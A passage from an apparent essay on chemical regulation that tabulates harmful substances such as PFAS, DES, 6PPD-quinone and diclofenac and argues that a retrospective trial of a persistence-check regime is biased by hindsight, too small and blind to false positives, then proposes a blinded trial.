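| PFAS | Persistence check | About 1949 | 1980 in workers, about 2001 in the public | Fish test wrongly reassuring |
| DES | None before patients fell ill | 1971 | 1971 | Cancer appears in the next generation |
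| 6PPD-quinone | Watchlist, from dead fish | 1990s, without a cause | 1990s for the deaths, 2021 for the cause | Standard fish survive |
| Diclofenac | Watchlist, from bird counts | Mid-1990s, without a cause | 2004 for the cause | Nobody counts common birds |

### Why the trial flatters the regime

The persistence check worked on CFCs and PFAS partly because people designed it after studying those chemicals. Cousins and colleagues based their case for it on CFCs, PFAS and PCBs, and Japan wrote its law after a PCB disaster. The check would have flagged none of the other three modern cases (DES, 6PPD-quinone and diclofenac), which are a fairer test because they didn't shape it.

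The triggers were also chosen with hindsight. Guessing which animals to count next is much harder than writing a rule about dead fish or declining vulture numbers once those harms are known. A new crystal that slowly released a toxic metal in landfills might set off none of the triggers above.

Six cases are also too few to measure how often a regime fails. Even if they were a random sample of harmful substances and regulators had caught all six, the true miss rate could still be as high as 39% at the usual 95% confidence level. The six cases are not a random sample, because people remember disasters that somebody eventually explained.

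All six substances were harmful, so the trial doesn't measure false positives. A better trial would include every substance first sold in one year, such as 1960, including those that caused no known harm. Assessors would see only the data available at the time, with names removed, and would decide how much of each substance to allow. The result would show how many useful products the limits would have held back for each harmful one they caught.
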